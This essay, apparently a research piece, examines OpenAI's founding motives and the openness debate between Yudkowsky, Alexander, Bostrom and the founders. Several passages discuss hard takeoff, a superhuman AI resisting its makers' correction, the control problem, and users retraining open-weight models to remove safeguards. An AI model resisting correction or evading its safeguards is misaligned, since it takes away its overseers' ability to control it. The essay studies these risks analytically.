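The suspicion that Altman mirrored Musk's views comes from Musk's lawsuit, and Musk is likely to remember their friendship this way because he is suing Altman for deceiving him. Some of the language does match. Musk told an MIT symposium that AI was probably the "biggest existential threat" to humanity, and a few months later Altman described superhuman AI in nearly the same words. But Altman had also read Bostrom by then, and he showed drafts of his essays to Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Amodei, which he would have had little reason to do if he only wanted to flatter Musk. Altman's email of May 2015 is better evidence for mirroring, because it appealed to Musk's fear of Google rather than to the dangers in Altman's essays. Altman probably chose which of his reasons to give Musk, but that doesn't mean he made them up.

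Hao also rejects Altman's reason for going ahead, that somebody would build AGI anyway. "Everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable," she writes, in a line that Wink quotes in a review. She has a good case about the spending race that followed ChatGPT, but a weaker one about 2015, when DeepMind was already trying to build AGI with Google's money. Even if Altman was wrong that somebody else would build it, he could have believed it.

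In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer said that, looking back, he saw Altman as "an incredibly ambitious young man" willing to give up one of the most coveted jobs in Silicon Valley to build a transformative technology. Altman began his answer with his belief in AGI, not with its dangers. However, he did not give up the job, running Y Combinator, until 2019.

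### The dinner at the Rosewood

According to Metz and colleagues, the Menlo Park dinner took place in a private room at the Rosewood hotel, near the offices of many venture capital firms. Brockman dates it to August 2015 in one blog post but implies July in another. August fits better with the account by Metz and colleagues, who put the dinner a few weeks after Musk's party on 18 July. Brockman named six guests besides himself.

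| Guest | Tie to MIRI or effective altruism by then | At OpenAI when it launched? |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Muehlhauser and Karnofsky read drafts of his essays | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Paid for the Future of Life Institute's grants, one of which went to MIRI | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | Reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | Attended the Puerto Rico conference | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Advised Open Philanthropy on grants | No |
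| Paul Christiano | Wrote a paper with Yudkowsky | No |
| Chris Olah | None established | No |

Amodei and Christiano had the closest ties, and neither joined at the start. According to To Vima, Brockman tried and failed to recruit Amodei and one of his housemates for the founding team. By 2016 Amodei shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Karnofsky. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) recounts that Amodei joined in 2016, after visiting Altman and Brockman and telling them that "no one understood what they were doing".

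On launch day Musk sent a congratulatory message to eight people: Sutskever, Brockman, Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman, Diederik Kingma, Pamela Vagata, Vicki Cheung and Trevor Blackwell. All eight were machine learning researchers or engineers, and none was known at the time for work on the dangers of AI.

In Brockman's account, the guests at a dinner about the public good wanted a non-profit, so that no other incentive would dilute the mission. They thought it had to do research at the frontier, which required the best researchers in the world. By the end of the dinner they were asking whether anyone could assemble such a group from scratch, and concluded that it was "not obviously impossible". Altman drove Brockman back to San Francisco, and Brockman offered to work on it full-time.

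The reasoning is coherent, but it makes a laboratory founded for safety hard to distinguish from one founded to win, because both would hire the same people first. Brockman's interest also depended on the technology. He had been sceptical of the excitement about deep learning and wanted to see that it worked. When a friend who had built Facebook's News Feed told him that simple algorithms with plenty of data did just as well as deep learning, Brockman put his phone in airplane mode and showed the friend Google Translate translating text through the camera. If neural networks had still been failing in 2015, Brockman would probably still have cared about safe AI but worked on something else.

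### Sutskever's last-minute yes

Sutskever mattered most. As a graduate student, he helped build AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and led much of the field to take up deep learning. Brockman wrote that the project lacked "an AI technical visionary" until he joined.

Musk told the jury in 2026 that he had played a central part in recruiting Sutskever. According to Local News Matters, Brockman testified that he had done much of the recruiting himself, and that Sutskever would agree to leave Google and then "waver" until a last-minute text message brought a yes. The emails support Brockman on the timing. Altman was already planning to put Sutskever on the board in November 2015, but on the morning of the launch Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Altman replied at 12.15, 75 minutes before the announcement was due, that Sutskever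 had just given his word.

They do not show who persuaded him, and both men probably helped. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition*, Brockman credited Musk with helping to win Sutskever with competitive pay, and said he had hoped that meeting Musk would persuade other candidates. *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Altman later called Musk a "talent magnet". Kingma wrote when he joined that the environment would be "really special" and that "Elon's involvement is awesome". A researcher could find all this attractive without having any opinion about human extinction.

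### What the researchers gave up

The first offer letters promised researchers a salary of $175,000 and a 0.25% stake in each group of startups that Y Combinator backed while they were there. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind would try to outbid OpenAI for everyone and proposed raising pay at once. The next day, the founders added $100,000 to each salary and asked the researchers to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

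Two months later Brockman sent Musk a list of what rivals were paying, which appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Facebook had verbally offered about $1.25 million a year to "Wojciech", evidently the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was trying to hire, was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. OpenAI's standard offer to newcomers was $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000.

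These numbers are the best evidence against the idea that the researchers came for money, but some gave up much more than others. Brockman estimated that 0.12% in Y Combinator stock was worth $125,000, allowing for the eight years before anyone could sell it. At that rate the founding team's 0.25% was worth about $260,000, and adding the higher salary brings their pay to about $535,000 on paper. Zaremba still gave up more than half of what Facebook had mentioned. Schulman may not have given up anything, since DeepMind had offered him only $250,000 and he thought he could get $300,000. Brockman later said that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by leaving Google, but OpenAI also treated him as a special case, and its 2016 tax return listed his pay as about $1.9 million.

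A pay cut also does not show why a person accepted it. Some recruits may have wanted to protect humanity, while others may have wanted to work with Sutskever, publish freely or join something that Musk was backing. When Altman told Musk that the team was ready for DeepMind's offers, he reported people saying that DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side". If he reported this accurately, it suggests that a moral appeal did work on them.

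### Writing for recruits and donors

Three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the announcement's opening paragraphs and told him to take great care over them. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote. Musk was describing the purpose of the announcement rather than of OpenAI, and any new laboratory would want its announcement to attract good people. The line is therefore only weak evidence that safety was a sales pitch.

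His and Altman's drafts are more telling, because they show what the two men thought would attract researchers. Both drafts promised to benefit humanity, without any need to make money, and to keep AI out of the hands of a few. Neither mentioned extinction or the problem of controlling a powerful machine. Brockman had told Musk in November that the message should appeal above all to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and most of that community thought such dangers were remote. The founders recruited much more with idealism and a promise of openness than with fear. Sutskever privately valued the openness for "recruitment purposes".

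Appeals to fear worked better on Musk, while a large funding figure helped persuade everyone else. The founders were willing to exaggerate their funding, whether for the cause or for the laboratory. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI later said that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Brockman admitted in his deposition that he had never given the $100,000 he mentioned in an email asking for donations, and that he did not believe Altman had given the $10 million it mentioned either.

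Altman also thought about when to speak publicly on safety. In June 2015 he and Musk had a letter calling for regulation, and Altman advised waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way. He could then introduce it with a message that began "now that we are doing this", and he expected more people to support it. A cynic would call this using safety for publicity, but someone who wanted regulation might also have chosen to wait.

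### "Our biggest tool"

By July 2017 Sutskever was telling Musk what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". He listed the best AI results each year, an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, more staff, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. None of these would make AGI safe, and an ambitious laboratory with no interest in safety could have used the same list, though Sutskever may have taken safety research for granted.

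In January 2018, Brockman sent Musk a plan for expansion in reply to Musk, who had just written that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". The reply contained the phrase that critics quote most, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep the moral high ground, Brockman wrote, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a non-profit, put more effort into safety, advise governments honestly and "be perceived" as a public good by other researchers.

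The word *tool* suggests a means to something else. But in the same passage Brockman said that OpenAI's safety work must be more than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions. He also wanted to tell the world that in a close race OpenAI would rather lose than destroy everyone. He seems to have seen no conflict between doing real safety work and earning a reputation for it.

Brockman probably got the phrase from Musk. According to notes of a September 2017 call included in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said that when OpenAI moved away from being a pure non-profit, it "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Four months later, Musk was losing patience and Brockman wanted to keep him, so Brockman had a reason to repeat Musk's words to him. The clearest case in the published record of someone possibly mirroring Musk is therefore Brockman in 2018, rather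 than Altman in 2015.

### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal. In one entry, written while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune dates the entry to September 2017, and Local News Matters dates it to August 2017. Sherwood News gives August 2018, which cannot be right, because Musk had left the board that February.

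Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, read the line to the jury in May 2026. The Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* reports that Musk's side presented the notes as key evidence that Brockman and Altman cared more about getting rich than about the mission. By then Brockman's stake in OpenAI, for which he had paid nothing, was worth nearly $30 billion. Molo asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman conceded he had not.

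Brockman explained that he had been at "a fork in the road", choosing between giving Musk control and raising money without him. A billion dollars, he said, would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. In *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*, he calls the line an "expression of a frustration, not a plan". He was franker in his deposition, where he said that money was a secondary motive but "definitely mattered" to him.

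That is believable and consistent with the rest of the journal. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He worried that if they promised to stay a non-profit and changed course three months later, "it was a lie". Someone who cared only about money would not have needed to argue with himself like this. The passages now public are much more about money, control and honesty than about whether AGI might kill anyone, but lawyers on both sides chose them for a dispute over those first three subjects.

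The journal's date limits its value as evidence about the founding. In 2015 OpenAI had no shares to give, and its founding documents said it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", as The Information reported. Brockman could hardly have joined it expecting to become a billionaire. He started to think about a fortune after the founders decided they needed far more money than donors would give.

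He and Sutskever admitted as much at the time. In their September 2017 letter to Musk and Altman, they said they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They compared this to experts who dismiss AI safety because they do not really believe that they will build AGI. They also asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, since his reasons kept changing, and added, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They could not tell after nearly two years of working with him, so a reader is unlikely to be able to tell from his emails.

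*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026. The verdict on his legal claims does not settle what the founders wanted in 2015.

### Sincere and useful beliefs

A belief can be useful to someone who sincerely holds it. A doctor who recommends a vaccine may be paid for every injection and still be right to think that it works. So even if safety helped OpenAI raise money, that doesn't show that its founders were insincere about it. Testing their sincerity requires cases in which a sincere founder and an insincere one would have behaved differently.

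Private conversation is one such case, because a slogan meant for outsiders has little use among insiders. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman proposed a bylaw in November 2015 requiring board approval for the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, with a reference to the bylaw in researchers' employment contracts. In the September 2017 call, while the founders were discussing company structures, Sutskever suggested that the mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" means existential risk, and "friendly" is Yudkowsky's word. In January 2018 Altman warned Musk that OpenAI's safety team had many concerns about a plan to raise money by selling digital tokens to the public.

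These exchanges count against the idea that the founders feigned concern about safety for the press. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because Musk was the audience for all of them. He was known to care about safety, and by his own account he had supplied about 70% of the cash. Messages between Altman, Brockman and Sutskever that they didn't expect Musk to see would be much better evidence, but few are public.

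The timing slightly supports the view that Altman's concern about safety was sincere. He published his essays about three months before he proposed the laboratory to Musk, when he had no OpenAI to promote. But before Brockman left Stripe, Altman told him that "we've been thinking about spinning up an AI lab through YC". Altman was therefore probably considering a laboratory by the spring, and the essays may have preceded the idea by less than three months. Brockman had less to gain when he named safe human-level AI as his life's goal, before he had a laboratory, a salary or Musk's attention.

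The best test of whether people believe what they say is whether they will give something up for it, and Brockman applied this test to Musk. In his journal for 6 November 2017, he considered why Musk would not put his personal fortune into OpenAI or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and "change everything", Brockman wrote, "then why not?" By the same test, the founders gave up little for safety until 2018. They promised to lose a race rather than win it dangerously, but they were far behind Google, and nobody had yet asked them to slow down.

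Even if every founder had been insincere, the appeal to safety could have worked only on people who already took the danger seriously. Few leading AI researchers did in 2015, but Musk did, and he had most of the money. If Altman told Musk what he wanted to hear, he was relying on a fear that Hassabis and Bostrom had encouraged and that Yudkowsky had spent fifteen years trying to spread.

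## The view that OpenAI broke with Friendly AI from the start

Yudkowsky thinks Musk was right to fear AI but did nearly the opposite of what he should have done about it. In a 2021 Twitter post, he wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nobody involved had done anything else that mattered by comparison. A LessWrong discussion of the post, *how to think about and deal with openai*, quotes his summary of the founders' lives as the harm of the launch "plus a rounding error". He was no less critical in 2025, when he told the journalist Ezra Klein, as Big Think reports, that on launch day he realised "humanity probably wasn't going to survive this".

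Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation in a 2023 interview. He recalled a conference about the dangers of AI that Musk attended, probably the one in Puerto Rico, where he had hoped that powerful people were finally noticing the problem. The result was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". Musk used to compare building AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky said Musk's solution was to put a summoning circle in every household.

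Yudkowsky's first reason is that the founders worried about who would own AI when nobody knew how to make one that was safe to own. He thinks openness would be dangerous even after somebody learned how, because he expects any method of controlling a powerful AI to involve strict limits on how hard it works at a problem. If the program were published, anyone with a copy could remove those limits and make the AI unsafe.

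His second reason is that OpenAI destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people who took the danger seriously. Some cooperation did exist, such as the Puerto Rico letter and DeepMind's outside oversight board. One commenter in the LessWrong debate argued that two leading laboratories are much harder to coordinate than one. They admitted that others would probably have appeared anyway, and that founding DeepMind would have been about as bad if it had been the second laboratory. Another commenter doubted that there had been much prospect of cooperation.

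Yudkowsky's guess about Musk's motives is less convincing. He said that Musk's friends had called Musk a Luddite for worrying about AI, and that Musk chose a project that sounded like openness and progress to make them stop. In the founding emails, Musk worries about DeepMind, talent and concentrated power, and nothing in them suggests that he was trying to look modern.

### MIRI's welcome

MIRI was much friendlier to OpenAI at the time. In *OpenAI and other news* (2015), published on launch day, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, called OpenAI the biggest news of the month. He was optimistic that it would produce "promising new AI alignment research in addition to AI capabilities research". Alignment means getting an AI's goals to match what people want, and capabilities research makes AI more powerful. Soares had talked with Altman and Brockman while they put the team together, and he looked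 forward to working with them.

In November 2021 Soares crossed out the optimistic sentence. He remembered feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism", but writing only from the optimism. He had meant to say that OpenAI would mainly make AI more capable, but that he hoped it would also do a good amount of alignment research.

MIRI was a small institute that hoped to influence the new and rich OpenAI, so it had good reason to be polite, and its original post is a poor guide to what its staff thought in private. The correction is a recollection from six years later, after OpenAI had become famous for GPT-3, a program that wrote fluent text. But the post shows that OpenAI's founders were in touch with MIRI's director before the launch, so if they ignored the institute's conclusions, they had probably had a chance to hear them.

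### OpenAI's case for openness

On the day of the launch, Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected it would, but said it would be "open source and useable by everyone", not only by Google. Levy then asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated the question "quite a bit".

Altman replied that humans protect themselves against the occasional Dr. Evil because most people are good and can act together. He thought many AIs would stop bad actors in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went "off the rails" or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. So he did offer openness as protection against both an AI nobody controls and a bad owner.

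OpenAI also argued that openness was the right policy for the time being. In March 2016 a fact-checker for *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. His reply, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, was that giving research away was best "in the short term", but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He said OpenAI would still give away the benefits. He repeated that many agents of about equal ability "could keep any one bad actor in check", and added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers. Musk approved the wording.

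The founders had allowed for secrecy from the start. In June 2015 Altman had proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Three days before the launch, his and Musk's drafts of the announcement still promised to spread AI "as broadly as possible", but Brockman and Sutskever (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, promised to distribute it as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". Altman left out the safety condition when he told Levy that any work OpenAI did would be available to everyone. Critics who attacked OpenAI for planning to publish everything were relying on that statement.

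### Alexander's argument

Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex six days after the launch. He thought Levy and the founders all discussed who would "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave. He wrote that if Dr. Evil managed to use one, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would at least have learned to control it. His case against openness rests on three premises.

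He argues first that AI may improve in a hard takeoff. His example is an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. He imagines scoring intelligence by how much work evolution had to do to produce it, with roundworms at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Nearly all the differences that matter in practice fall between 99 and 100. Evolution also seems to have made that last step through crude changes such as bigger brains, whose size was limited by the birth canal. Computers don't have this limit, so programmers who built an AI as clever as a cow might get the rest of the way by simulating more neurons.

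Alexander invented the scale, and it doesn't show how quickly a machine would cross the last point. He also relies on the short time between the first spears and nuclear weapons, but much of that progress came from knowledge people passed on to their children rather than from better brains. Still, if the premise is true, giving everybody an AI would achieve little, because very soon after the first useful one appeared, nobody could be said to "have" it.

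Alexander's second premise is that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. After years of engineering and testing by tens of millions of people, Google Maps still occasionally directs someone off a cliff, and Google then corrects the program. A machine more powerful than its makers might resist correction, even if it understood that they had made a mistake. Alexander asks how people would react if aliens said they had created humanity, had meant it to eat its children, and wanted everyone to line up for the missing gene. Testing would not necessarily solve this, because a machine that behaves well when it is only as intelligent as a cow could cause trouble in far more ways once it is superhuman.

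The last premise is that publication helps the least careful builder. Alexander imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less to do, so he wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him enough of an advantage to win. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery and then stops to test, Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch on the AI without testing it. Openness therefore lets "the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

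Alexander then asks what danger could be bad enough to justify this. He argues that if AI develops slowly, a government will notice a company growing too powerful and can break it up or regulate it. A company could escape this only if its AI became strong enough to defeat the American military before anyone reacted, which would be a hard takeoff. In that case, giving Dr. Evil the research would be a terrible idea even if the AI obeyed its owner. So he thinks openness does little good in a slow takeoff and great harm in a hard one.

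Alexander's argument about fast takeoffs is good, but he is too relaxed about slow ones. He jokes that he could live with Larry Page ruling the world, and says that such outcomes are not nearly as bad as the destruction of the human race. But a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which is also an existential risk by Bostrom's definition. Alexander also mostly treats governments as the remedy, although they can misuse AI too.

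Alexander was not sure the founders were wrong. He hoped they knew something he didn't, and worried that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by careful people who saw reckless teams pulling ahead. He also hoped they had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had proposed one to Musk six months earlier, though Alexander could not have known that.

### Bostrom's paper on openness

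Bostrom (2016) examined the same question at much greater length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* and reached a less definite answer. He thanked all three of DeepMind's founders for comments and none of OpenAI's, but his paper is hardly an argument in DeepMind's favor.

He separates two problems. The control problem is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that whoever has such an AI uses it for the common good. Openness may help with the political problem by making it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits, as Musk hoped, but it makes the control problem harder because it brings competitors closer together. Suppose a laboratory finishes its AI and then needs six months to build and test the controls. If it has a year's lead, it can stop to do this and still be ahead. If rivals have the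 same code, stopping may hand the lead to someone less careful. Using a safety method that makes the AI run a hundred times slower carries the same risk.

Bostrom also gives a simple model that puts numbers on how much publication can help a small group. Suppose that an AI requires *k* key ideas and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. The chance that one researcher finds a given idea within *y* years is

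p = 1 − e^(−r × y)

and the chance of finding all of them is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. A group of *n* researchers finds ideas *n* times as fast, which gives it a higher chance, *q*, of finding each one.

If *p* is 10% and the group has ten members, *q* is about 65%. If the AI requires five ideas, the group has a 12% chance of building it and the lone researcher has one chance in 100,000. If others have already published four of the five, the group's chance is 65% and the lone researcher's is 10%. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out the cost of computers. But it shows why a careless lone researcher matters much more when research is published openly.

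He was sceptical that many AIs would keep one another in check. He pointed out that there were always many competing humans, and this did little for the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them. Laboratories that copy one another's published code may also build AIs with the same flaw, and these could all fail together. Openness might therefore produce more AIs but less variety among them.

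Bostrom was more sympathetic to OpenAI's other argument. If dangerous AI is still far off, anything a laboratory publishes now would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little harm. Outsiders can also help a laboratory see its mistakes, especially about safety, where people easily fool themselves. He thought laboratories should share safety techniques in any case. But he saw a problem with starting open and closing later. A laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not committed to sharing anything, so its early openness gives little protection against a future monopoly.

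That August, Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that others who worried about AI safety also disagreed with one another about openness. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal to teach machines about human happiness Yudkowsky had criticised, took OpenAI's side and answered Alexander directly in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing. If he was right, Dr. Amoral would need that computing as well as a download. Hibbard also wanted the public to oppose large secret projects.

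### The January 2016 exchange

On 2 January 2016, someone emailed Musk Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for the safety problem. The sender said there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and wanted to hear Musk's answers to them. The sender's identity is unconfirmed because the released copy hides the name. Demis Hassabis, who knew Musk and had reason to dislike OpenAI's plans, could have written the email, but so could other people.

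Sutskever's reply summed up Alexander's three premises fairly and accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk endorsed the reply within minutes. The collection contains no reply from Altman or Brockman, who had also received the email.

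Sutskever wrote about what would follow if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, without saying that he expected a hard takeoff. But his plan makes sense only if he thought this was a serious possibility. He didn't mention the argument that many AIs would check one another, which Altman had given Levy three weeks earlier. The only reason he gave for sharing everything in the short term was that it helped recruitment. Bostrom pointed out that any laboratory has this motive, whether or not it cares about the world, because researchers like to publish and build reputations.

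The founders were therefore closer to their critics than they sounded in interviews. Sutskever and Musk accepted that publishing the science of a powerful AI could be disastrous, and disagreed with Alexander mainly about when the danger would begin. They did not hide this entirely, since Brockman told *Wired* much the same thing in March.

But Sutskever answered only the objection to openness. Even a secretive OpenAI would be a second laboratory trying to build AGI before DeepMind, without first working out a theory of how to make it safe. A rationalist essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, puts this well: however dangerous DeepMind was by itself, a close competitor makes it more dangerous. The founders' real departure from Yudkowsky was to compete without such a theory, and becoming less open did not change that.

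### What has happened to the premises

OpenAI became less open, much as Sutskever had said it would. In 2019 it held back the full version of its text-writing program GPT-2 for nine months. It sold access to GPT-3 but did not release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose how it had built the model, citing competition as well as safety. OpenAI had already warned in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. It did release the weights of two smaller models in 2025, but Bostrom's point about commitment has held up very well, because OpenAI's early openness did not bind it once it had something valuable to protect.

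The retreat is weaker evidence that the founders were acting on Alexander's argument, because a company that wanted to keep its customers would have made most of the same choices.

Alexander's version of the hard takeoff, in which AI goes from the level of a cow to superintelligence in a month, now looks wrong. AI has improved over years, with each new model doing a little more than the last. But the steady progress so far does not rule out a sudden jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which is the part Yudkowsky cared about most.

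Events have partly supported the premise that safe AI is harder to build. Companies found that training a model to follow instructions also made it more useful, so safety and speed have not always conflicted as they do for Dr. Good. But users who have a model's weights can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, usually at far less cost than building the model. This is a modest version of what Yudkowsky said about deleting the limits. Neither fact establishes whether people can control a machine much smarter than they are.

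Hibbard was right that building the best models would take enormous amounts of computing, which for now rules out a lone Dr. Amoral starting from published papers. With open-weight models he would need much less, because their makers have already done the training. The best of them now come from Chinese companies, and OpenAI's secrecy did not prevent this. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all publishing regularly before OpenAI had done anything, as Bostrom noted in 2016, though some commenters in the LessWrong debate blamed OpenAI for making openness fashionable. Nobody has yet used an open model to cause a catastrophe on the scale Alexander feared, but none of these models is a superintelligence, so his main worry remains untested.

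Altman's prediction of many AIs has come true in a way. Several companies now have models of broadly similar power, though they got there by competing more than by sharing. It is unknown whether these models would restrain one that went wrong. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that nobody knows how to make a good AI, so there would be no good ones to send against the bad one.

Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries think better of OpenAI. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), posted on a rationalist forum, judged that OpenAI had reduced existential risk overall, mainly by releasing products useful enough to attract public attention and faulty enough to make the dangers concrete. Alexander and Bostrom had not weighed this benefit in 2015 and 2016. On the EA Forum, Yudkowsky and Soares also praised OpenAI for publishing an alignment plan, though they thought it would fail, and challenged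 DeepMind and Anthropic to do the same.

Bostrom's worry about pausing has become more pressing. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading companies' models, and those companies are close to one another. A laboratory that needed six more months to make its AI safe would have about as little opportunity to pause as in his example.

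## Whose ideas are in OpenAI's mission statement and Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of the principles by which it would pursue its mission, commits it to stop competing with a careful rival that is about to build AGI first, and to help that rival instead. The promise resembles Bostrom's ideas, but it appears in none of the founders' known plans from 2015. Reading those plans and OpenAI's later statements in order can help show which ideas the founders started with, which they added, and where each may have come from.

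### Altman's plan of June 2015

The first known statement of the mission is in an email Altman sent to Musk on 24 June 2015. Altman wrote that the laboratory would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", which he called the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He then added that safety in general should be "a first-class requirement".

Wanting to build the first AGI fits Yudkowsky's claim that the first superintelligence may determine the future, but ambitious people in any field want to be first. Individual empowerment is harder to trace to Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Yudkowsky wanted a single AI to act on the wishes humanity would share on reflection, and Bostrom preferred collaboration between projects. Altman apparently thought that spreading power among many people was the safest course, an idea that Scott Alexander attacked that December.

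Altman suggested that five people govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide the hard cases. Moskovitz was Open Philanthropy's main backer, but this is only a weak link between the plan and effective altruism. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were technology billionaires who had taken up philanthropy, which is enough to explain why Altman named them. By November Altman was proposing a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would later elect two outsiders, and he no longer mentioned the three philanthropists.

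Yudkowsky wanted the builders of a superintelligence to have no larger vote than anyone else, so he would have objected to Altman giving the deciding votes to five rich men from one industry.

The bylaw Altman proposed in November is closer to the literature on AI risk. It would have given the board a vote before OpenAI released dangerous technology. Such a vote could guard against somebody misusing a published program, but it may come too late if the danger is a machine that its makers cannot control, as Yudkowsky thought, because the trouble may start while the machine is still in the laboratory. Musk's reply discussed ownership and pay but not the bylaw, and no later message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* returns to it.

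### The launch statement

The founders came closest to Yudkowsky's proposal in the opening paragraphs that Musk drafted on 8 December 2015. Musk wanted AI to be "an extension of all individual human wills" and to evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". This sounds like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (volition means will), a plan for an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more.

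The two ideas differ in the part that Yudkowsky thought mattered most. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that extended people's wills in the ordinary sense would give Fred the box he asked for, but Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would give Fred the box with the diamond. In his draft, Musk also did not explain how to add up conflicting wishes. Altman sent back a revision 65 minutes later that left out the phrase about the sum of humanity, and with it any allusion to Yudkowsky that Musk may have intended.

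Other phrases from Musk's draft did survive in the published post by Brockman and Sutskever, which calls AI "an extension of individual human wills" and appeals to "the spirit of liberty". Musk may not have invented them, since Brockman had sent him an earlier version of the post on 22 November. The published emails contain only a link to that version, so they don't show whether it already included the phrases.

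Both men's drafts had warned against concentrating the power of AI. The published opening replaced the warning with a promise to distribute AI as "broadly and evenly" as "is possible safely". The founders' emails repeatedly express fear of a single powerful company, but Google could have made the same promise. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the condition about safety the day after the launch, so it was there from the beginning. Further down, the post warned that human-level AI could do great damage if people built it or used it incorrectly. This warning covers both an AI nobody controls and an AI in the wrong hands, without committing OpenAI to a view about which is worse.

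### The Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, and The Next Web covered it on 10 April in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). OpenAI says the Charter reflects a strategy refined over two years with feedback from "many people internal and external to OpenAI". The Charter names no drafter. Altman had sent Musk a nearly finished version on 2 April. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later.

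The draft defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable *creative* work, and the published version dropped "creative". Both versions define AGI in economic terms. The Charter doesn't mention the two things that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom most, which were machines far beyond human ability and how quickly a machine might reach that level by improving itself.

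| Charter clause | Closest forerunner | How strong is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should benefit everyone | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Strong in wording, but the wording is common |
| AGI should not concentrate power | The founders' own emails | Strong |
| OpenAI will do research to make AGI safe | Yudkowsky, then Bostrom | Strong on the aim, weak on the method |
| OpenAI will stop competing and assist | Bostrom on races | Strong on the reasoning |
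| OpenAI must lead in capabilities | Shane Legg's criticism of Yudkowsky | Moderate |
| OpenAI will publish less over time | Alexander and Bostrom on openness | Strong |

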